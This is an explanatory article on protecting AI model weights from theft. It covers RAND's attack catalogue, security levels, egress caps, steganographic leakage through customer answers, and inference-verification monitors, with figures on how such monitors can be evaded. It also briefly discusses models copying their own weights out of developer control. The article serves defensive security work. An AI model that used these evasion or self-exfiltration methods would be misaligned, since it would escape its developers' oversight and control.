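# How AI developers guard model weights against theft, and why they say little about it

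## Model weights and the ways they can be stolen

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google spend very large sums producing the weights of their leading models, then sell access to the models while keeping the weights on tightly controlled servers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without paying the developer or being bound by its safeguards. Exfiltration is the security term for moving data out of a protected system without permission, and guarding a model against theft mostly means preventing the exfiltration of its weights.

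How developers guard model weights is only partly public. The US research organisation RAND (2024) wrote in *Securing AI Model Weights* that companies hold information about their defences that they cannot responsibly share. It added that one security team's private view of the threat can have consequences far outside the company.

### What weights are and where they sit

A language model turns input text into output text through an enormous amount of arithmetic. Engineers choose the structure of the calculation, called the architecture, before training begins. Training then adjusts the numbers used in the calculation, called the weights, until the outputs are good. Running the trained model to produce answers, called inference, requires the weights, the architecture and enough computing hardware, but nothing else from the developer.

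In 2024 RAND put the size of a leading model's weights in the terabytes, based on an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, and expected later models to be larger. A model with a trillion weights, each taking up 16 bits, fills two terabytes. A thief may need less, because a version rounded to four bits per weight fills half a terabyte and, according to RAND, still performs decently. Size helps the defender somewhat, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than a transfer of a few pages. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture but not its weights, although two terabytes of weights fit on a portable drive.

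A model's weights rarely exist in just one copy. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: the machines that train the model, the research environment where staff study and adjust it, the company's internal deployment, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and the premises of any outside organisation that runs the model itself. The security team may also overlook backups, snapshots left over from training, and copies that researchers meant to delete. A thief needs only the least protected copy. The developer cannot simply disconnect the system that holds the weights for the public service, because customers expect answers at any hour.

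A developer can encrypt a weight file on disk and while it travels between machines, but inference uses the actual values, so in practice some chip has to hold them unencrypted. For large models that chip is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, a company that sells language models, notes that weights pass through GPU memory during inference, just as customers' prompts do. Without special hardware, the firm that supplies the computing infrastructure can read anything in the host machine's memory, according to Cohere's *Security Model*.

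Newer hardware reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it. In confidential computing, as described in Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the weights stay encrypted until secure components in the GPU have verified the environment. The GPU then decrypts them inside a region of its memory that hardware firewalls close off from the operating system and the cloud company's administrators. The weights still exist there in unencrypted form, and Anthropic's post on its research into the technique refers to servers that hold "cleartext model weights". Anthropic's accompanying paper covers only inference and warns that insecure backups may defeat the protection.

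### What a thief gains

The most obvious gain for a thief is avoiding the cost of training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars once data and engineering are included. Instead of paying for all of this, a thief needs hardware for inference and knowledge of the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND estimated that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

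A thief can also run the model without the developer's safeguards. Some of these run on the developer's servers, including filters that screen prompts and answers, monitoring for suspicious use, and bans on accounts that misuse the service. A stolen copy runs without them. Training also builds the habit of refusing some requests into the weights, so a stolen copy keeps it, but a determined thief can remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, describes how people who download published models undo safety training with a little further training. The same methods would work on a stolen model. The review adds that attackers may use published models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, since nobody monitors what they try. A thief with the exact weights of a deployed model would presumably find this easier, and could test attacks in private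 before using them on the public service.

How long the advantage lasts is less clear. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft by a rival state could erase years of technological lead. That is hard to reconcile with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which estimates that the best closed models are less than one year ahead of the best published ones on prominent benchmarks. On that estimate, a thief who wants to use a capable model without supervision gains some months over someone who downloads one for free. Benchmarks may understate the gap in particular skills, and a few months could matter a lot if the stolen model were the first to be really useful for, say, designing a pathogen. The case for guarding weights is strongest for the newest and most dangerous models and weakens as each model ages.

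Theft of weights is also permanent. A developer can't disable a stolen copy the way it could change a stolen password, because retraining or withdrawing the model has no effect on copies held elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that when companies publish weights, hosting sites can later remove the model, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already made. Theft also leaves the original in place, so the developer may not know about it. RAND observes that most intrusions by well-resourced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them.

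### Four losses that are often confused

People speak of "stealing a model" when they mean quite different events, and a control that stops one may do nothing about another.

Copying a model's weights gives the thief the model itself. This usually means taking a file, but an outsider can also try to work out the weights from the model's answers, each of which carries a little information about them. This method is called model extraction. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary customer access to recover one component, the embedding matrices, of several OpenAI models. They did not extract a whole frontier model, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed about how feasible that would be, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

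Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The new model imitates the original's abilities without taking its weights, so even perfectly securing the weight file would not prevent distillation.

Thieves can also steal a developer's knowledge of how to train its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues published in July 2026, compares this loss with the loss of weights. Stolen weights are useful at once and require no research, while a stolen training method produces nothing until someone with enough computing power, data and engineers applies it. It can then improve every model they build afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. A spy who had learned of it before publication would have had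 no model to run, but could have used it to improve any language model they later trained. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

Finally, a model might copy its own weights to a place its developer does not control, which is called self-exfiltration. There may be no outside thief, so this fits awkwardly into a field built around human attackers. All five classes of attacker in the RAND framework describe people, with budgets and working time. Some defences against people also apply to self-exfiltration. The stricter measures that RAND lists include a standing test in which software inside the protected servers tries to replicate itself and contact an address on the internet. Such a test could expose leaks that either a misbehaving model or a spy could use.

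Protecting weights from theft serves no purpose when the developer has deliberately published them, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek did with R1. RAND excludes such models, reasoning that guarding particular copies of a public file achieves nothing. Whether weights need protection depends more on the model than on the company. OpenAI, for example, has published the weights of some models but keeps those of GPT-5 private.

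### RAND's catalogue of attacks

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from the 2024 RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six from government national security posts, and combined their views with published evidence. It then listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help someone reach and steal weights, in nine categories. A method was included if there was evidence of its use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that remain secret. The examples below are all from RAND, and most concern targets other than AI companies.

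| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The LastPass breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer; a fix had existed for over two years |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Attackers trick staff into giving up passwords, or guess them |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Intruders at DigiNotar, a firm that vouched for the identity of websites, exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians |
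| Bypassing the security system altogether | 3 | Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token with overly broad permissions |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A malicious package got into a prerelease version of PyTorch, a common toolkit for building models |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Over 15 years, 17 families of malware used USB devices to reach computers with no outside network connection |
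| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Hackers entered the US government's personnel office with a subcontractor's credential |
| Human intelligence | 5 | A state bribes or threatens an employee, or trains an agent to apply for a job |

The Microsoft accident probably exposed more data than the weights of a leading model would take up, and no attacker caused it. The nine categories are largely separate routes to the same file, so, as RAND stresses, extra spending against hackers does not make up for a weakness to bribery or burglary.

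The experts also scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the victim was an average technology company with ordinary defences. Eight vectors were probably feasible only for states. The experts disagreed little about everyday hacking but a great deal about more exotic methods, especially side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from traces such as a machine's radio emissions, and large private stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers know of and the defender does not. RAND describes the final scores as a rough centre of expert opinion and gives reasons to think they understate the danger, mainly that most of the advanced state operations known to its interviewees never became public.

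### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest class of attacker a system could probably stop. The table summarizes these definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | People and time | Budget, up to |
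|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, mostly states | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
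| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, by choice or under coercion. Insiders are at the same level as criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures differ. A developer at SL2 is therefore not protected against its own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

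The step from SL3 to SL4 is larger than the difference in attackers' budgets, because SL4 attackers can also draw on state resources, including legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred SL4-class operations a year, whereas SL5 covers the handful that a state cares about most. A company that stops at SL3 is therefore open to attacks that are fairly routine for a major intelligence service.

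For each level, RAND also gives a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures a system would need, including everything in the levels below. The requirements rise steeply. For example, SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, meaning that each should hold even if the other fails completely, while SL4 calls for four and SL5 for eight. RAND claims less for the levels meant to stop stronger attackers. It says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most attacks of the class it is meant to stop, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

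These levels are expert judgements rather than measurements. The interviewees largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed fundamentally about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a claim that a company is "at SL3" is closer to an informed opinion than to a certification.

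The scale has come into use anyway, probably because it lets companies and outsiders discuss how strong a defence is without going through its details. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) defines its technical goal as moving a developer from SL3 to SL4, by lengthening the time a covert theft takes from minutes or hours to days or years. Developers' policies also use numbered levels. One safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends level 2 for a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, on the grounds that society could adapt after a leak and that tighter security would hold back innovation too much. It recommends level 4 for a model that could automate AI research, but says the whole field must adopt that level.

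RAND's 2026 report applies the same scheme to training methods, with five matching levels and 44 attack vectors. Six of the vectors are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out of people in conversation. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but knowledge of training methods is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most valuable ideas are small enough to leak in a chat at a party.

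## Limits on how fast data can leave the servers

A one-page answer from a leading model takes up about three kilobytes, while the model's weights take up terabytes, so a server can answer a great many questions while sending out much less data than a thief would need. An egress limit uses this difference by capping the data that can leave the servers in a given time at roughly what customers need. A thief who has already broken in then has to take the weights slowly, which gives the defenders more time to notice the theft and cut the connection.

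A cap on the total amount of outgoing data could do more than delay a theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing models' answers, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. A cap applies to everything that passes through the network connection, whereas most security controls block particular routes and fail against a route that nobody thought of.

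AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made an early, detailed case for this stronger version in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). It depends on whether all the text a model ever produces is about as large as the model itself, which Greenblatt thought might be true of a company's best model. If customers generated far more text than the model read in training, the company would usually have done better to spend more on training. Under a common rule of thumb, developers train on about 20 tokens for each weight, so Greenblatt guessed that the number of tokens generated might be roughly comparable to the number of weights. He gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to attack the building instead of the network, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. He added that he was not a security expert and that a better estimate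 would need usage figures that only the companies have.

### Anthropic's "preliminary" limits

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced egress limits. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company met its ASL-3 Security Standard, which sets requirements for protecting weights from criminals, corporate spies and other non-state attackers. Anthropic had added more than 100 controls, many of which it said followed good practice elsewhere. It described the egress limits as more unusual and experimental, and called them "preliminary".

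The limits slow the traffic leaving the computing environments that hold the weights. They also help detect theft, because it would show up as unusual bandwidth use, which security systems could then block. Anthropic expected the permitted rates to become so low over time that even an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems significantly would find it very difficult to take the weights undetected. The rates were presumably not that low in May 2025. Anthropic also said that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no physical connection to the outside, and that the limits were a step in that direction.

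A company can't set a sensible cap without knowing what data normally leaves its systems and why. In its announcement of the new protections, Anthropic called the limits a "forcing function" for understanding and governing these flows, and said the work had helped it detect and respond to attacks. A company would get these benefits even if its cap were still too high to stop a theft.

Later documents contain little more detail. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress limits first among ten notable controls and said they made the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It didn't give a figure for the cap. A thief who knew the figure could plan a theft that stayed just below it. The limits were still on the list in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. By then Anthropic had redacted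 its caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so an outsider can't tell whether the egress limits have known weaknesses.

### How long a theft would take

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) is the best public attempt to put numbers on these limits. In its scenario, a thief has taken over the servers and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot enter the building. The defender has sized the network connection to fit customer traffic and checks that everything going out has the format of an ordinary answer. The thief therefore hides pieces of the weights in answers sent to many customer accounts that the thief controls. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends blocking any outgoing message from an inference server that doesn't match an incoming request, which would push a thief towards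 this method.

The number of days the theft takes is

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction of that size left after the thief compresses it. E is the number of bits the service sends to an average user per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the data in each answer that can carry stolen material. If the defender has the same chance p of detecting the theft every day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is (1 − p)^T.

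Brown and colleagues based their figures on a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, so M is 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 3.6 terabytes. They assumed 100 million daily users and judged that a thief could control at most 0.2% of them, or 200,000 accounts, without arousing suspicion. They set s at 0.1 and the daily chance of detection at 0.1%. At ten pages of text a day, an average user receives 240,000 bits. The thief can collect 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, about 600 megabytes, and needs 6,000 days to take the whole model. The chance of going undetected for those 16 years is 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.25%.

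The table repeats the calculation for services that also send images, voice and video, and for a thief who first shrinks the weights to 1/32 of their size.

| What the average user receives per day | Time for full weights | Chance of success | Time at 1/32 size | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.25% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
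| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | over 99.9% |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | over 99.9% | 7 minutes | over 99.9% |

One image a day helps the thief more than 32-fold compression does. The image is 1.5 megabytes, about 50 times the size of the ten pages of text, and the defender has to let it through.

The daily chance of detection is the least certain input. Brown and colleagues call it highly situational and chose a low value because they expected a careful thief to keep activity down. If it were 1% instead of 0.1%, a thief taking compressed weights through text alone would succeed 15% of the time. A thief who could also use images would still succeed 96% of the time, because the theft would take less than four days. Better monitoring therefore helps much more when the cap already makes the theft take months.

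The paper lists several other limits of the calculation. It does not account for faster thefts being easier to detect, so the chances of success for the very fast ones are probably too high. Its inputs are single estimates or ranges rather than probability distributions. It also ignores the computing work that compression would require on the victim's own servers, which the defender might notice. The calculation begins after the break-in, so the percentages are not the chances that an attack on a real company would succeed.

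Even so, the formula shows what a developer can change. Sending less data to each user lowers E, and stricter checks on who opens accounts lower N. A thief with 20,000 accounts would need ten times as long as one with 200,000. Inference verification, which checks that an answer is what the model would have produced, lowers s.

### How small a thief can make the weights

Companies already compress their models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed version has to work well immediately. A thief can accept a copy that needs more training first, as long as that training costs far less than training a model from scratch. Brown and colleagues set out to measure how much further a thief could compress a model.

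The paper's clearest result is for Qwen2-1.5B, a small published model with 1.5 billion weights. After the model was compressed from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and trained further, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although its figures give about 14-fold. At 0.58 bits per weight, or roughly 28-fold compression, the score fell to 48.4%. This is the closest tested level to the 1/32 in the worked example, so the thief in the right-hand columns of the table may get a noticeably damaged model. With 16-fold compression, the text-only theft would take 375 days and succeed 69% of the time.

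A model with 7 billion weights did worse. Compressing it only about 10-fold, to 1.52 bits per weight, lowered its MMLU score from 70.5% to 48.5%. The researchers had given it a twentieth as much further training as the smaller model, which may explain the loss.

The larger ratios are extrapolations. The paper suggests that 160-fold compression might be possible for Llama 3 70B, a published model with 70 billion weights, but it reports only how far the compressed weights were from the originals, because there weren't enough resources to run full evaluations of the compressed model. In one family of models, larger models had smaller errors at the same level of compression, which would be bad news for developers if it held for frontier models. MMLU is also a weak test of the abilities a thief would want. A compressed model could keep its general knowledge but lose the ability to carry out long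 programming tasks, and the paper did not test for this.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make theft harder by changing the weights. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Another defence keeps altering the stored weights without affecting the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found a way for a thief to undo this, at least for a single layer. They preferred forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a stolen copy but don't slow the theft.

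### Caps in software and in hardware

A cap is only useful if an attacker cannot lift it. If software on the company's network enforces the limit, an attacker who gains control of that software can raise the limit or switch it off. An attacker with less control may find a type of traffic that the company has exempted. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic listed reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as remaining work, but did not say whether any of them affected the egress limits. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that a very basic processor could count outgoing data, which would avoid the complexity of modern processors and operating systems.

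*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft of the first version of a standard for reaching SL5, adapts a US government catalogue of security controls. Its control SC-7(10) requires hardware that physically limits the data leaving a "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines with direct access to the weights. The company still monitors the traffic, but the limit is supposed to hold even if every other mechanism fails and nobody notices the attempted theft. Detection plays a larger part in Anthropic's description, in which the limits slow a thief down so that someone has time to intervene.

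The draft gives no number for the cap and leaves each organisation to choose one based on the size of its model and the threats it faces. The figures from Brown and colleagues allow a rough estimate. If an attacker can use the whole connection and has shrunk the weights to 1/32 of their size, the cap would have to be about 2.5 billion bits (300 megabytes) a day for the theft to take a year. That is enough to send ten pages of text a day to about 10,000 people, but the service in the worked example has 100 million users.

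A cap this strict could suit a company's own researchers but not a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues have internal use in mind: the network around their enclaves has no outside connection and serves no public customers, and they expect more of the most capable models' value to come from doing research inside the company. The estimate also makes Greenblatt's hope of capping total output below the size of the weights less plausible. The model would produce 500 billion words a day for the 100 million users, exceeding its number of weights in less than four days.

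Developers can make better use of limited bandwidth. The SL5 draft suggests keeping systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave, removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, and sending out only summaries of results. The strongest model could also plan an experiment for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out.

A public service would need to compress the answers themselves. Greenblatt proposed placing a weaker model outside the protected servers to predict what the stronger one will write, so that the servers need to send only corrections to the prediction. He thought a hundredfold reduction was plausible. On the figures above, this would raise the number of users from about 10,000 to about a million. In a first experiment with small models, his colleague Fabien Roger compressed the answers to less than one bit per token. The results suggested that reaching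 Greenblatt's target of 0.1 bits would probably take further measures.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* takes the idea much further. A weaker model drafts a reply and asks a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave the stronger model's servers. The researchers suggest that the most capable models could communicate only in this way, with looser caps on weaker models. On the easier tests, the weaker model gained almost as much from questioning a copy of itself as from questioning the stronger model. The stronger model's answers mattered more on harder problems, but the method helped little on competition mathematics. The tests covered only mathematics, science and programming, where an answer is clearly right or wrong. The researchers also warn that a thief could use the same methods to get more information through a capped connection.

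### Where a cap fails

Images, audio and video are the most obvious problem, as the table shows. SC-7(10) relies on a model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and it requires other controls where it isn't. For services that use separate systems to produce images or speech, Brown and colleagues suggest putting the cap between those systems and the servers that hold the language model, so that only text has to cross it. This helps less if the model that needs protection generates the images or video itself.

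Running a model at many sites weakens the cap at each one. If 20 data centres hold the same weights and each has a cap that would make theft take a year, a thief inside all of them could take a different part from each and finish in 18 days. Anthropic said in its February 2026 report that its main models run on its own service and on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In August, according to ai.rud.is, the company said that weights will become harder to protect, partly because of new computing capacity at providers whose security varies. A company that copies a model to a new site over the network also has to make an exception to its own cap, because the copy is terabytes in size.

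The SL5 draft confines each weight enclave to a single building and forbids network links between enclaves. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that these rules may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and speculates that the sites could exchange updates once a day on physical media.

Limiting network traffic does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. Greenblatt's examples of attacks that would still be possible include staff smuggling out storage devices and intruders drilling through the walls. He still thought forcing thieves into physical attacks would be a big win, presumably because these are riskier and harder to carry out from another country. The encrypted media in the SL5 draft could also be stolen, so the draft requires physical safeguards for them as well.

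Smaller models make every cap less effective. Greenblatt later wrote that his proposal looked somewhat less compelling because companies, particularly OpenAI, had begun to favour smaller models that do more reasoning before they answer. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion weights. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a thief could take a model of that size through text alone in 333 days, or in about 10 days if it were compressed to 1/32 of its size. He noted that companies can partly make up for this by keeping the reasoning on their servers, since users don't usually need to see it.

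A thief who can't get the weights out may instead run the model on the developer's own machines, without its safeguards. Greenblatt considered this much less bad than losing the weights, and thought it would be hard to keep up without the company eventually noticing.

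## Checking a model's answers for hidden data

A thief who controls a server can hide stolen data in the answers sent to customers, a technique called steganography. An egress limit can slow this theft but can't stop it while the service keeps answering. The technique works because a language model could continue most sentences in several reasonable ways, and the thief can encode the stolen data in the choice between them.

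A filter that only reads the text is a weak defence. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*, restate a theorem from 2002 which implies that, if standard cryptography works, a message can be hidden from any practical test as long as it is no larger than the amount of randomness in the text. (The earlier version mentioned above had "Detect" in its title instead of "Prevent".) The paper proposes removing almost all of the randomness from the defender's point of view. A computer's random choices come from a seed, a starting number that determines every "random" number after it. A trusted machine that knows the seed can work out which word the model should have chosen at each step.

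### Repeating the computation

A model gives every possible next token a score. In many systems, the server uses a seed to generate a random number for each token, adds it to the score, and picks the token with the highest total. Rinberg and colleagues propose that the company log every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the exact versions of the model and its software. An isolated verification server would repeat the computation for a random sample of the logged answers, using a trusted copy of the model. If the results differed by more than normal variation between runs could explain, the security team would investigate.

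The verification server reads the prompt and the finished answer together in a single pass and computes which token should have come next at each position, given the text the customer had received up to that point. This is typically three to ten times as fast as writing the answer again. It also keeps one small difference from ruining the rest of the comparison. If the server wrote its own version and produced "the cat sat beside" where the original had "the cat sat on", the two texts would diverge from there.

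The sample of answers checked can be small. If 1% of answers carry hidden data and are scattered at random, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. Recognising them is harder, because answers without hidden data don't match perfectly either.

### Why honest answers differ slightly

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits but perform far more additions, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests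 the server is handling.

These tiny errors can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. *DiFR*, a companion paper (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), cites a test in which a large Qwen model was given the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and produced 80 different answers. In the paper's own experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between the original server and the checker. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three candidates.

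The checker therefore needs to measure how bad a mismatch is. The simplest score in *DiFR* is the gap between the total for the token that the checker would have picked and the total for the token that the server sent. Here is an invented example for the next word after "The cat sat on the":

| Token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total | Gap if the server sent this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
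| mat | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0 |
| rug | 4.60 | 0.68 | 5.28 | 0.02 |
| sofa | 4.50 | −0.90 | 3.60 | 1.70 |

The checker's expected word is "mat". If the server sent "rug", a small rounding difference could be the reason. "Sofa" would look just as natural to a reader, and the model scores it almost as highly as "rug", but rounding is very unlikely to close a gap of 1.70.

Rinberg and colleagues use the gap to estimate how likely ordinary numerical noise was to produce the token, and flag the token if that likelihood falls below a threshold. The company sets the threshold by running the check on traffic it knows contains no hidden data. Loosening the threshold reduces false alarms but gives a thief more tokens to choose from.

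The threshold also limits how much a thief can send without being flagged, however the thief hides the data. If the checker would accept only one token at a position, the thief can send nothing there. If it would accept two, the choice between them can carry one bit. Without a check, the thief could choose any token from a vocabulary of about 65,000, and each choice could carry 16 bits. Rinberg and colleagues suggest, as a simplified picture of their results, that about 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one. The thief could then send an average of 0.02 bits per token, roughly a thousandth of the capacity without a check.

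### What the tests found

The researchers tested the scheme on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. They took 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens in reply to each. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of honest tokens got the worst possible score, so the researchers added a check on how highly the model had ranked the token before the random numbers were applied. A token with a bad score counts as "suspicious" if the model ranked it near the top and "dangerous" if it didn't.

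With both checks, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity on Qwen3-30B-A3B, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model through a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The 200-fold figure assumes that the thief could otherwise use the whole channel, which would turn the answers into gibberish. Brown and colleagues assumed that the thief could use a tenth of each answer. Compared with that, a limit of 0.5% would make the theft take about 20 times as long, although the two papers measure capacity slightly differently. In Brown and colleagues' worked example, stealing heavily compressed weights through text alone would take about ten years instead of 188 days.

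The 0.5% is a worst case for the prompts tested, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be much smaller. But a thief could look for prompts that produce more near-ties than ordinary conversations do, a possibility the researchers leave for future work. Longer prompts, of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, made the results slightly worse.

The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate for the headline result below 10⁻², or 1%, but the body gives it as 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The charts show the rate in percent, so the abstract is probably missing a percent sign. The rate is the share of honest tokens that the checker wrongly flags as dangerous, and an answer can contain hundreds of tokens. If errors were independent, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false flag at a rate of 0.01%, and more than 99% would at a rate of 1%.

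### From single tokens to an alarm

Even 0.01% is too high for a company to raise an alarm at every dangerous token. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine the scores, because a defender doesn't know whether a thief will concentrate the data in one customer's answers or spread it across many. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. In runs of 250 honest answers, the rule raised a false alarm at least 98% of the time. It also missed every simulated leak by a thief who didn't know the seed, because it classed the altered tokens as only suspicious.

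Their alternative looks at whole answers and keeps a running score of the evidence. The checker first learns how often honest answers contain a mismatch with a gap above a certain size. The score starts at 1, rises after each answer with such a mismatch, and falls or stays the same after each answer without one. Suppose at most 10% of honest answers contain such a mismatch. At the largest step the method allows, an answer with one multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.5. The average multiplier for honest traffic is then at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. A thief who causes extra mismatches pushes it up.

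The checker does this for seven gap sizes at once and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that honest traffic ever reaches this level is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Adding another 1 in 200 for errors in measuring the honest rates brings the total false-alarm risk to at most 1%. The guarantee holds only if the server was honest when the company measured those rates, and only while the model, hardware, software and mix of prompts remain unchanged.

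This method caught every simulated leak by a thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms in the tests. A thief who knew the seed could make the altered tokens look much more like rounding errors. The table shows results for the fastest such leak tested on each model.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest answers with a mismatch | Leak, bits per token | Runs that raised an alarm within 250 answers |
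|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 0.030 | 0% |

The method failed on the two models where honest mismatches were most common. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A tiny rounding difference could change which parts are used and so have a larger effect on the result. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but say four models are too few to establish it.

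The leaks that escaped detection were slow. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief uses about 0.2% of a 16-bit channel, within the 0.5% limit that Rinberg and colleagues had calculated. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that stealing the weights at such rates may be too slow to be worthwhile, but that small secrets would still get out. These could include an encryption key, which would let a thief who had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights decrypt it.

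Hidden data would be easier to detect if honest answers varied less. Karvonen and colleagues note that special software can make a model's answers exactly repeatable on fixed hardware, so a checker could look for any difference. Real services, however, often mix several kinds of chip and software. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the server could instead settle near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, which would leave a thief fewer choices.

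### What the company still has to trust

The scheme assumes that a thief may control the servers that answer customers, but not the verification server, which needs its own protection. The verification server also holds a copy of the weights, so a thief could steal them there too. But it is easier to defend because it doesn't need to be fast and can run simple code on separate hardware. It needs to send out little more than a verdict on each answer, so the company can limit its outgoing data much more tightly.

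The log has to be complete and accurate. A thief could escape detection by sending answers that never reach the log, or by logging a clean version of an altered answer. Rinberg and colleagues suggest cryptographic records that would reveal later changes. The company must also choose which answers to check in a way the thief can't predict.

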